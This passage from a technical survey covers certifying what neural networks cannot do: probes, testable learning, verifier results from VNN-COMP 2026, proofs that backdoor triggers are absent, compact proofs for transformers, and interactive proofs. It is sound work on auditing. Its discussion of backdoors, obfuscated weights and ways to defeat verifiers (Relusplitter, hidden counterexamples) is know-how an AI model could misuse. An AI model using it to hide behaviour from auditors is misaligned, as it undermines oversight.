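This small difference is enough to predict labels slightly better than chance. To label a new point, the algorithm puts it at a random position in the sample with a guessed label. It fills the earlier positions with correctly labelled examples and the later ones with randomly labelled examples, then runs the refuter. If the refuter classifies the sample as unfittable, the algorithm reverses the guess. The prediction is right at least 50.017 per cent of the time on average, and boosting turns this weak predictor into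 an accurate learner.

*Agnostic Learning by Refuting* (Kothari and Livni, 2017) proved the corresponding equivalence for agnostic learning. Here the refuter must distinguish labels that correlate with some classifier in C from coin flips. To build a refuter from an agnostic learner, one trains the learner on half of the sample and checks whether its hypothesis beats guessing on the other half. The proof of the other direction again replaces labels gradually, then uses a kind of boosting that changes only the labels. Because this leaves the distribution of the points unchanged, the equivalence holds separately for each distribution. In Vadhan's result, boosting also changes how often each point appears, so the learner and refuter must work for all distributions.

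### What this means for probes

None of these papers discusses probes, so the conclusions in this subsection are inferences.

A single trained probe can sometimes certify a claim about the whole class. If an agnostic learner with ε = 0.02 returns a hypothesis that errs on 48 per cent of examples, its guarantee implies that every classifier in C errs on at least 46 per cent, apart from sampling error and the learner's small chance of failure. Standard training methods offer no such guarantee for arbitrary activations. Logistic regression, for example, finds the linear probe with the lowest logistic loss. A few extreme outliers can make that probe inaccurate even when another linear probe makes very few errors, so a high error from logistic regression does not show that every linear probe does badly.

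The table shows when a certificate for the whole class appears feasible. "Hard" means that, for some distributions of activations, no efficient method can certify the claim for most samples with random labels or, in the second row, for every sample on which the claim holds with a wide margin.

| Class of probes | Claim to certify | Difficulty for arbitrary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | no probe is perfect | easy, by linear programming |
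| Linear | every probe errs on at least 1 per cent | hard under Daniely's stronger assumption |
| AND of more than log n linear probes | no probe is perfect | hard under the k-SAT assumption |
| DNF with more than log n terms | no probe is perfect | hard under the k-SAT assumption |
| Parity of some activations, rounded to bits | every probe errs almost half the time | hard under the k-SAT assumption, even for uniformly random bits |

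*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) relies on the same k-SAT assumption, which suggests that certificates are also hard to obtain when the probes are neural networks.

Real concepts pose a further difficulty because their labels are not random. Suppose a concept is present exactly when two activations have different signs. It may be that no linear probe can read it, but an improper learner could fit it well with a quadratic function, and the learner's low error would not show whether a linear probe could do the same. Kothari and Livni point out more generally that a refuter need only recognize pure noise, whereas a property tester must also recognize structured labels that no classifier in C fits, which can be harder.

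To check an auditing method, an auditor might also want test data on which probes provably fail. Random labels almost certainly work, but Li and colleagues give evidence that for small DNFs no efficient method can produce labels that are guaranteed to work. Suppose a procedure can label any L points so that no function in C fits them. Then, given 10L points with random labels, any L of them whose labels match the procedure's output are a short witness that no function in C fits the data.

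Almost every labelling has a witness. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, any large enough collection of labellings contains every possible pattern on some set of L points, including the pattern that the procedure prints there, so the labellings without a witness cannot form such a collection. Li and colleagues conclude that the procedure cannot exist if random k-SAT, with suitable parameters, has no such witnesses even for a verifier that flips coins. This assumption is stronger than the one about algorithms, because Feige, Kim and Ofek showed that short witnesses can exist where no efficient refuter is known.

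### Testable learning

Most of the hardness in the table depends on unfavorable distributions of activations. Daniely notes that when the inputs are uniformly distributed, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed factor of the best halfspace's error. An auditor who relied on this result would have to know that the activations follow the assumed distribution, because otherwise the guarantee no longer applies and the auditor gets no warning.

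Testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023, adds a check of the assumption. Lange and Qiao (2025) state its two requirements in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*. If the data have the assumed distribution, the algorithm must return a hypothesis with high probability. If it returns a hypothesis on any data, the error must be at most opt + ε with high probability. The algorithm may reject data that do not have the assumed distribution. When it returns a hypothesis with a high error, the auditor can therefore conclude that no classifier in C fits the data well, without trusting the assumption.

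According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), much of the progress has come from algorithms that combine two steps. They first estimate moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, and check that these roughly match the moments of a reference distribution such as a Gaussian. They then fit a polynomial to the labels. This approach has worked for halfspaces, intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and small formulas.

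Both steps may cause problems for probes. With 1,000 activations, there are about 42 billion products of up to four activations, and smaller values of ε require products of even more. A trained network's activations may also be far from Gaussian, in which case the algorithm rejects them and the auditor gets no certificate.

Some testable learners guarantee only that the error is at most a constant times opt, plus ε, which gives a weaker certificate. For example, if the constant is 4, ε is 0.02 and the hypothesis errs on 40 per cent of examples, then every classifier in C errs on at least 9.5 per cent.

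Two papers extend the idea. *Relatively Smart* (2026) uses certifiers, which return a number where testers only accept or reject, as a benchmark for learning on each distribution separately. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) applies self-checking algorithms to property testing, where the task is to decide whether labels come from a class or are far from every member of it. When the class is halfspaces, this is close to what an auditor of linear probes wants to know.

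Lange and Qiao prove that letting an auditor ask for the labels of chosen points cannot make testable learning much faster than ordinary agnostic learning from random examples. In the simplest case, the points are uniformly distributed and the labels are either coin flips or come from a classifier in C that outputs "true" on half the points. We can tell which by choosing a random function f, answering all of the learner's queries with f, and keeping only the examples whose labels agree with f.

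If the labels are coin flips, the remaining points are still uniform, so the learner must return a hypothesis, which will err about half the time. If a classifier in C produced the labels, the remaining points may no longer be uniform, but f agrees with the classifier on all of them. The learner must either reject the data or return an accurate hypothesis, and either outcome distinguishes this case from coin flips. A fast testable learner with queries would therefore give a fast refuter and, by Kothari and Livni's equivalence, a fast agnostic learner without queries.

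Checking the assumption can also take more examples than learning under it. For monotone functions of n bits, where changing a 0 to a 1 never changes the output from true to false, agnostic learning under the uniform distribution takes about 2^(√n) time and examples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. But Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that testable learning needs 2^(Ω(n)) examples.

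## What verifiers achieve on trained networks, and how these differ from random instances

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network and a claim, such as "no image within this distance of the photograph gets a different label", and tries to prove the claim or find an input that breaks it. A complete verifier always does one or the other, given enough time. The hardness results so far concern random formulas and networks built from random numbers, but auditors check trained networks. Verifiers settle many claims about trained networks within seconds, but mostly when the network has few inputs or the claim allows only small changes to one input.

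### How a complete verifier works

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output is a + b, and the claim is that it never exceeds 2.5. The verifier encodes the opposite, a + b > 2.5, as a constraint alongside the equations for the neurons. If no input meets all the constraints, the claim holds.

The next step is to bound each neuron. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2, and the output is at most 4, which is too weak a bound. A neuron is stable if its input never changes sign. Stable neurons cause no trouble, because ReLU either copies the input or returns zero, but both neurons here are unstable.

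For an unstable neuron, the verifier replaces the bent graph of ReLU with a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains it. If the neuron's input z lies between −2 and 2, the triangle allows every output that is at least 0, at least z and at most (z + 2)/2. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 1. All the constraints are now linear, and the largest output they allow is easy to compute:

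a + b ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits on a neuron, say a, and treats the two cases separately.

- **x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0:** a is 0 and b is at most 2, so the output is at most 2.
- **x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0:** a equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the triangle for b still allows an output of 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The verifier therefore splits this case on b. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the output is x₁ + x₂, and otherwise it is 2x₁. Both are at most 2.

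The output is at most 2 in all three final cases, which proves the claim. With N unstable neurons there can be up to 2^N cases, so a verifier is fast only if its bounds settle most branches early.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the year's best tools follow this pattern and compute their bounds on graphics processors. Most tools also attack the network first, since finding a counterexample ends the search. One of them, NeuralSAT, adds the clause learning used in modern SAT solvers.

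Solving a linear program at every step is slow for large networks, so many verifiers use simpler shapes. One is the zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by a multiple between −1 and 1. Unlike separate intervals, a zonotope preserves the fact that the two neurons' inputs in the example add up to 2x₁.

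### Where the relaxations stop

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions. Their proof, like Wurm's, encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks.

The triangle relaxation is also loose on Wurm's network. For an input z between 0 and 1, the network computes the literal a as 2·ReLU(z − 1/2), because the other term is zero there. The relaxation allows a any value up to z, and "not a" any value up to 1 − z. At z = 1/2 both can therefore equal 1/2, which cannot happen in the network itself. If every input is 1/2, the three literals in each clause can sum to 3/2, which exceeds the cap of 1, so the relaxed output is m. The triangle relaxation therefore cannot certify absence for any 3-SAT formula without splitting.

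Splitting on whether z is above or below 1/2 amounts to setting the variable to true or false. Setting every unassigned variable to 1/2 still satisfies any clause with two or three unassigned literals, so the relaxation detects a contradiction only when clauses with a single unassigned literal force values that eventually conflict. DPLL solvers detect contradictions in the same way. We can therefore turn the search tree of a verifier that splits only on these neurons into a tree-shaped resolution refutation of similar size, and the exponential lower bounds for random 3-SAT apply to the search tree.

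In the two-neuron example, no method that relaxes each neuron separately to a convex region can prove a bound below 3, because the triangle is the smallest such region. Salman and colleagues described this limit in 2019 as a convex relaxation barrier. In their large experiments, even the best relaxation of this kind left a considerable gap between what they could prove and what attacks could achieve.

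Multi-neuron relaxations avoid this barrier by treating several neurons together. In the example, every possible combination of x₁, x₂, a and b satisfies a + b ≤ 2, so the smallest convex region containing them all does too, and the claim follows without splitting. However, the computation needed to describe such regions grows quickly with the number of neurons in each group. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, instead adds selected inequalities that involve several neurons.

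Relaxing even large groups of neurons jointly does not help on networks built from random 3-SAT formulas of large constant density. On any small enough set of inputs, the fake averages that make sum of squares fail on Wurm's network match those of a real distribution. They therefore satisfy the joint relaxation of any group of neurons that together depend on at most some fixed fraction of the n inputs, and the relaxed output is still m. Only experiments can show whether trained networks are easier to verify.

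### What the 2026 competition measured

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, in 2026, and eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150 points. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the regular track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

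The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on seven benchmarks. The time limits are averages per claim.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
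| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Claims about the collision-avoidance networks originally took between seconds and days each to check, and some runs never finished. α,β-CROWN now often checks one in about two seconds. These networks have only 300 neurons and five inputs, so a verifier can also divide the set of inputs into small boxes and check each box separately. In a similar benchmark, with between two and six inputs, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 claims about a controller's entire state space.

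For the image classifiers, each claim covers only a region around one image. If that region is small enough, most neurons are stable, and a network with 138 million parameters can be easier to verify than a much smaller one whose inputs vary widely. The percentages also do not show how hard a typical claim is, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic method could verify, and the transformer benchmark excludes both those and images for which an attack succeeded.

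An auditor also has to trust the verifier. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many of these answers were harmless to certification, such as the 955 from a tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. A false "proved" is more serious, and it can be detected only if someone finds a counterexample.

On the transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 claims, whereas α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200, so ACT received full marks under the scoring rules, but that score is not evidence that the extra 77 proofs are correct.

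Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal for the competition is to require proofs that others can check. Until then, most of these results are weaker than a certificate of absence, because the auditor sees the verdict but not the proof.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make a network easier to verify through certified training, which computes bounds on what the network could output if the input changed slightly and penalizes weights for which these bounds allow a wrong answer. The bounds usually come from interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network layer by layer, as in the first bound of 4 in the example. Networks trained this way are less accurate.

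One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers trained this way. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, an image counts as certified if the verifier proved that the network labels it correctly under every allowed change. A change of 2/255 means each colour value may move by at most two of its 255 steps.

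| Images and allowed change | Network | Correct without changes | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

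Ordinary training reaches more than 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and even the mildest guarantee lowers that by about ten percentage points. A guarantee at 8/255, a change that people barely notice, lowers it by almost forty.

The first two rows also show that a network with a lower certified figure is not necessarily less robust. If we count every timeout as a success, the standard network could be robust on up to 72.6 per cent of images and the wide one on up to 74.6 per cent. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its images.

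### Ruling out small backdoor triggers

An image classifier has a backdoor if a small pattern, the trigger, makes it give an attacker's chosen label to almost any image containing it. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) try to prove that small classifiers of handwritten digits have no trigger of a given size.

The method picks a few random images, five in the example below, and tries to prove that no single trigger fools the network on all of them. For each possible trigger position, it lets the pixels there take any value and keeps the rest of each image fixed. Bound propagation then gives, for each image, conditions that the trigger's pixels must meet to fool the network. If no trigger at any position can meet the conditions for all five images, the set is safe.

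A safe set of five images gives little evidence about other images, so the method repeats the test with new sets. A trigger that worked on 90 per cent of images would fool all five in a random set with probability 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, so at most about 41 per cent of sets could be safe. For a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons and the target label 0, the test stopped after 95 sets. This was the minimum under its error limits, and stopping there required all 95 sets to be safe. If a trigger worked on 90 per cent of images, the chance of this would be about 10^−37.

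The evidence is strong, but the claim covers only one fixed pattern in one fixed position that works on most images. It leaves open whether some stamped image gets the wrong label. Pham and Sun could verify most of the clean networks they tested, and in some of the others they found working triggers that nobody had planted.

A different guarantee comes from Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, whose detector adds random noise to images and measures how strongly the network's answers lean towards a single label. An alarm is certain if the trigger changes each image by a distance of less than

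σ × (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)),

where σ is the noise level, π is the probability that the trigger still works under noise, s is the alarm threshold and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With π = 0.95 and s = 0.4, this is about 1.9σ. For small random triggers, the guarantee covered between 40 and 98 per cent of the attacked networks, depending on the data set. It works in only one direction, however. If there is no alarm, the network may still have a trigger that is larger or more sensitive to noise.

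### A proof about every input of a small transformer

Most of the claims so far concern inputs close to one given input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves lower bounds on a transformer's accuracy over all its inputs. The transformer reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

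The model has 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running it on all of them is feasible and gives its exact accuracy. Shorter proofs rely on knowing how the model works. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. As a result, the model usually outputs the largest number.

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Suppose the input is (30, 50, 7, 20), and consider the arrangements that keep 50 as the maximum and 20 as the last number. If the model is right on all of those that fill the remaining places using only 50, 20 and 30, or only 50, 20 and 7, it must also be right on the original input. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million, and the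 certified accuracy is still 95.3 per cent.

| Proof method | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through all triples of numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-path matrices | 2^21 | 61.0% |

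The difference between the third and fourth rows comes from a trick. Suppose we want a lower bound on the sum of two terms, 10y and −10y + e, where y is 0 or 1 and e is an error between −1 and 1. Minimizing the terms separately gives a bound of 0 − 11 = −11. If we first move the second term's average, −10y, into the first term, the minima are 0 and −1, so the bound is −1. If we don't understand which parts of a model cancel in this way, we have to write the proof as if they don't.

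The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was noise without structure. The matrix that determines attention is the product of several others and is very close to a rank-one matrix. But when they simplified the factors separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They expect the same problem in larger networks, where there may be no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer.

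*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work in the same line and treats such proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since an accurate and simple explanation gives a tight bound and a short proof. Even the cubic method would be too slow to certify a large language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^15 triples. The method also covers only a single attention layer.

### How far this is from a language model

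The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. Size is therefore not the only obstacle, although current large language models have thousands of times more parameters. The claims are also much broader, because an auditor of a language model usually wants to cover all prompts up to some length, not the neighbourhood of one prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt in the set. A faster verifier has to use the model's internals or a compact description of the set.

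So far, researchers can verify individual parts of such models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds on attention in each of GPT-2's first two layers for small changes to a few sample inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies sparse networks that researchers train to approximate a layer, because their features are easier to interpret. It proves an upper bound on how far the sparse network can deviate from the layer when each word's vector can move anywhere in the convex region spanned by its synonyms.

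Their verifier cannot propagate this set of inputs through the whole model, so they use samples to estimate which values reach each layer. They propose to link the layers by certifying that every output of one block falls inside the box of inputs assumed for the next. The boxes their verifier could handle were too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

### Do trained networks resemble random formulas?

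SAT solvers show how much structure can matter. They routinely solve formulas from chip and software design with hundreds of thousands, sometimes millions, of variables. On random formulas near the satisfiability threshold, they reach their limit at a few hundred. In 1997 Selman, Kautz and McAllester challenged researchers to prove a hard random 3-SAT formula with 700 variables unsatisfiable, and Dubois and Dequen succeeded only in 2001. Feige and Ofek's spectral method handled far more variables, but only on formulas with more than a hundred times as many clauses per variable.

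Expansion, which forces resolution proofs of random formulas to be long, accounts for much of this difference. Formulas from engineering usually describe components that share only a few signals, so a solver can often find a contradiction in a small part of the formula. A neural network's wiring helps the solver less, because in a fully connected layer every neuron depends on every neuron in the layer before. Training does not change these connections, so whatever makes a trained network easier to verify than a random one must lie in its weights or in the set of inputs.

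The competition includes networks of both types. Its SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. The networks have at most 700 hidden neurons, and the average time limit was 100 seconds. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula but refuted none of the unsatisfiable ones.

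SuperSimple, a tool that bounds the output but never splits, reported proofs for 31 of the unsatisfiable formulas and gave 14 wrong answers elsewhere in the benchmark. If these networks behave like Wurm's, a relaxation without splitting should prove none of the formulas unsatisfiable, so rounding errors are a likely cause of the 31 reported proofs.

Another benchmark has 32 randomly generated networks with only two inputs each, and five tools settled all the claims about them, so random weights alone do not make a network hard to verify. With two inputs, a verifier can cut the square of possible inputs into small pieces, but with 100 inputs, halving each range once gives 2^100 pieces.

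These results are consistent with trained networks being easier for verifiers than random formulas, but they do not establish it. VGG-16 is thousands of times larger than any of the networks built from formulas, but the claims about it cover tiny regions, while a SAT ReLU claim covers every assignment. None of the benchmarks tests the same claim on a trained network and a random network with the same architecture. That comparison would be simple to run and more useful to an auditor than the current mix of benchmarks.

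In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, training produced structure that a certifier could use. The largest singular value of the attention matrix, which measures how much the matrix can stretch a vector, is about 620 times the second largest. In a random matrix the two would be close. Models with larger ratios tended to have tighter accuracy bounds for proofs of the same length.

Interpretable structure does not always give a useful bound. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features in a stand-in for layer 6 of GPT-2 before and after replacing words with synonyms. Training the stand-in for verification cut its certified error by about 90 per cent, but they could still certify only two or three of the 20 features as unchanged. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of paraphrases that replaced a single word.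 An accurate description of a network's usual behaviour can still fail on the rare inputs that a certificate must cover.

Randomness can sometimes help a certifier, as it does in semirandom formulas above the spectral threshold, but in the random quadratic network the best known certificate is about 31 per cent above the true maximum. Whether a network is trained or random is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to certify. For a verifier that splits on neurons, what matters more is how many neurons are unstable over the set of inputs and how much precision their relaxations lose in combination.

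An adversary can change both without changing what the network computes. Suppose the input z of a neuron always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and outputs z, but one can replace it with two unstable neurons, because

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

At z = 2 the triangles allow each new neuron any value from 0 to 1/2, so the relaxed result can be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, although the true value is 2. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, systematically makes stable neurons unstable while preserving the network's function. On a benchmark that mixes original and altered networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 claims. PyRAT, which came third overall, settled 78 per cent, and SuperSimple settled 43 per cent.

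Adversaries can also hide counterexamples. The competition's SoundnessBench includes networks whose counterexamples are placed so that standard gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find them. On its 60 claims, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39, PyRAT found 7 and CORA found none. The best tools therefore often found counterexamples hidden this way, but the benchmark's designers aimed to defeat only common attacks, not every efficient algorithm.

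## Certificates supplied along with the model

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN has to find its own proof and spends most of its running time searching for it. If someone else supplies the proof, the auditor only has to check it. This can make a large difference. For example, almost every random 3-SAT formula with n variables and between about n^1.4 and n^1.5 clauses has a short witness of unsatisfiability, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time.

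### A witness for random 3-SAT

Feige, Kim and Ofek (2006), in *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas*, build their witness from small groups of clauses like this one:

- (a or b or c)
- (a or d or e)
- (b or d or f)
- (c or e or not f)

Every variable occurs twice, and exactly one literal is negated. Under any assignment, each of the variables a to e contributes 0 or 2 true literals, while f and "not f" together contribute exactly 1, so the total is odd. Four odd numbers have an even sum, so at least one of the four clauses has an even number of true literals. The same argument works for any group with an even number of clauses and an odd number of negations in which every variable occurs an even number of times. Feige and colleagues call such a group inconsistent.

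An inconsistent group is not yet a contradiction, because a clause with exactly two true literals is satisfied. The witness must also show that any satisfying assignment would leave only a few such clauses, and two numbers are enough for this. The imbalance I is the sum, over all variables, of the difference between the variable's occurrences with and without negation. The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of an n by n matrix. Each clause adds 1/2 or −1/2 to this matrix for each pair of its variables, with signs chosen so that, for any assignment, a clause with both true and false literals adds 1 to the quadratic form and a clause with three equal literals subtracts 3.

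These numbers limit how a satisfying assignment can distribute its true literals, as in the first step of Feige and Ofek's algorithm. At most (3m + I)/2 literals are true, and at most (3m + λn)/4 clauses have both a true and a false literal. Therefore, at most (I + λn)/2 clauses can have exactly two true literals.

The witness lists t inconsistent groups, with no clause in more than d of them. Each group contains a clause with exactly two true literals, and each such clause accounts for at most d groups. A satisfying assignment can therefore exist only if

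t ≤ d(I + λn)/2.

If the list is longer than this, the formula is unsatisfiable. An auditor can compute I and λ from the formula, so somebody else has to supply only the list of groups.

For a million variables and n^1.4 (about 250 million) clauses, the list has about 250 million groups of 16 clauses each, and each clause is in about 16 groups. (These figures leave out constants.) I and λn are each about 16 million, so the two sides of the inequality are of the same order. If the number of clauses grows by a constant factor c, the left side grows by c and the right side only by √c, so the inequality holds once c is large enough.

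The argument would be simpler if the groups shared no clauses, but Feige and colleagues could not show that enough such groups exist. About n such groups together use n^1.2 clauses, so another random group of n^0.2 clauses is likely to include a clause already used.

Checking the list takes a few billion steps. For a million variables, the earlier search time of 2^(O(n^0.2 log n)) is about 10^95 steps if we ignore the constant.

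### Could short proofs lead to an algorithm?

Müller and Tzameret turned this argument into polynomial-size refutations in TC0-Frege, the proof system with counting gates described earlier. In *Sparser Random 3-SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem*, Tzameret then looked for a way to get from short proofs to a refutation algorithm that does not have to find the list.

He starts from the fact that no formula can have both of these:

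- a long enough list of inconsistent groups
- an assignment that gives almost every clause an odd number of true literals.

A proof system has feasible interpolation if every short proof that two such things cannot coexist yields a fast algorithm that takes a formula and identifies one of the two that the formula lacks. A random formula with n^1.4 clauses has the list, so the algorithm would have to identify the assignment as missing. Together with I and λ, this output refutes the formula.

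Under cryptographic assumptions, TC0-Frege does not have feasible interpolation. Tzameret shows that a weaker system, whose lines are ORs of quadratic equations with small whole-number coefficients, also has short proofs of the fact above. He leaves open whether this weaker system has feasible interpolation. If it does, a polynomial-time algorithm can refute random 3-SAT formulas with n^1.4 clauses. Tzameret also takes this implication as a sign that feasible interpolation would be very hard to prove for the system.

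### Who could supply a witness for a network

If a developer had a program that computed a certificate of absence from a network's weights in polynomial time, the auditor could run that program and then check the certificate. Together, these two steps would form an ordinary efficient certifier, so if no such certifier exists, neither does the program. A supplied certificate can therefore avoid the hardness results only if the supplier has much more computing time than the auditor or has information beyond the weights.

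The maker of an object often knows facts about it that others can't find. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product. Someone who draws a random formula has no such advantage, because the record of the draw is just the formula. A training record contains much more than the final weights, including the data and all the intermediate weights, but nobody has shown how to extract a certificate from it.

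The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, hopes to use this record. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to monitor training, detect structure as it appears in the weights, and turn it into advice for a program that estimates how often the model fails. The plan starts during training because a trained network could be obfuscated. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what it computes. If someone rewrote a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

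### Proof by conversation

A prover with enough computing time can convince a verifier without supplying a short witness. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers random questions from a weak verifier. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, every problem solvable with polynomial memory has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. These problems include unsatisfiability and absence claims about networks with finitely many possible inputs.

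A tiny example shows how a conversation can prove that a formula has no solution. Take the formula a and (not a or b) and (not b). With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial

p(a, b) = a × (1 − a(1 − b)) × (1 − b)

is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The prover claims that p adds up to 0 over the four assignments.

1. The prover adds p(a, 0) and p(a, 1) and sends the result, g(a) = a − a². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0.
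2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5. The prover must now show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) equals g(5), which is −20.
3. The prover sends h(b) = p(5, b) as a polynomial in b. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −20 and picks a random number for b, say 3. It then computes p(5, 3) = −110 from the formula and compares this with h(3).

If the formula had a solution, the true sum would be at least 1, and the prover would have to send a false polynomial in step 1. Two different polynomials of degree D agree on at most D numbers, so at a random number the false polynomial almost certainly has the wrong value. The prover must then defend that value in the next step, and so on until the verifier computes the last value itself. With 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, the verifier can do its arithmetic modulo a prime above 2^1000. A cheating prover then succeeds with probability at most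 30,000/2^1000.

The verifier does little work, but in step 1 an honest prover has to add up 2^999 terms for each value of the first variable, unless it has a shortcut. The auditor also cannot pass the transcript on as a certificate, because a later reader would have to trust that the questions were random.

### When the claim depends on human judgement

In step 2 the verifier set a to 5, which is neither true nor false. This works because the verifier has the formula and can compute with it. If the behaviour is "a person would call this output harmful", that person's judgement is part of the computation, and nobody can say how they would judge an output containing a 5 where there should be a 0 or 1. Theorists model such a judge as an oracle, a black box that the verifier can query but not inspect.

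*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no interactive proof works for all computations with an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore study robust computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers change. The verifier then needs to ask the oracle only about 1/ε questions, up to factors that depend on the protocol. With ε at 1 per cent, for example, a prover who falsified more than 1 per cent of the answers would have less than a 0.7 per cent chance of passing 500 random checks.

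Spot checks alone are not enough, because later questions may depend on earlier answers, and a prover could invent questions to suit its answers. In one protocol, the prover first commits to all the questions and answers by sending checksums, then proves level by level that each question follows from the previous answers.

A certificate of absence is not robust in this sense, because "no output is harmful" becomes false if a single answer changes. A claim with a margin is more robust. If people judge 1 per cent of a fixed list of outputs harmful, the claim that at most 5 per cent are harmful stays true even if almost 4 per cent of the answers change.

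### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which prove each answer to a fixed verifier. Suppose a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. It can also output the equations 212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53 and 212 − 159 = 53. The first two show that 53 divides both numbers, and the third shows that any common divisor must divide 53. The verifier needs only simple arithmetic, regardless of how the model found the answer.

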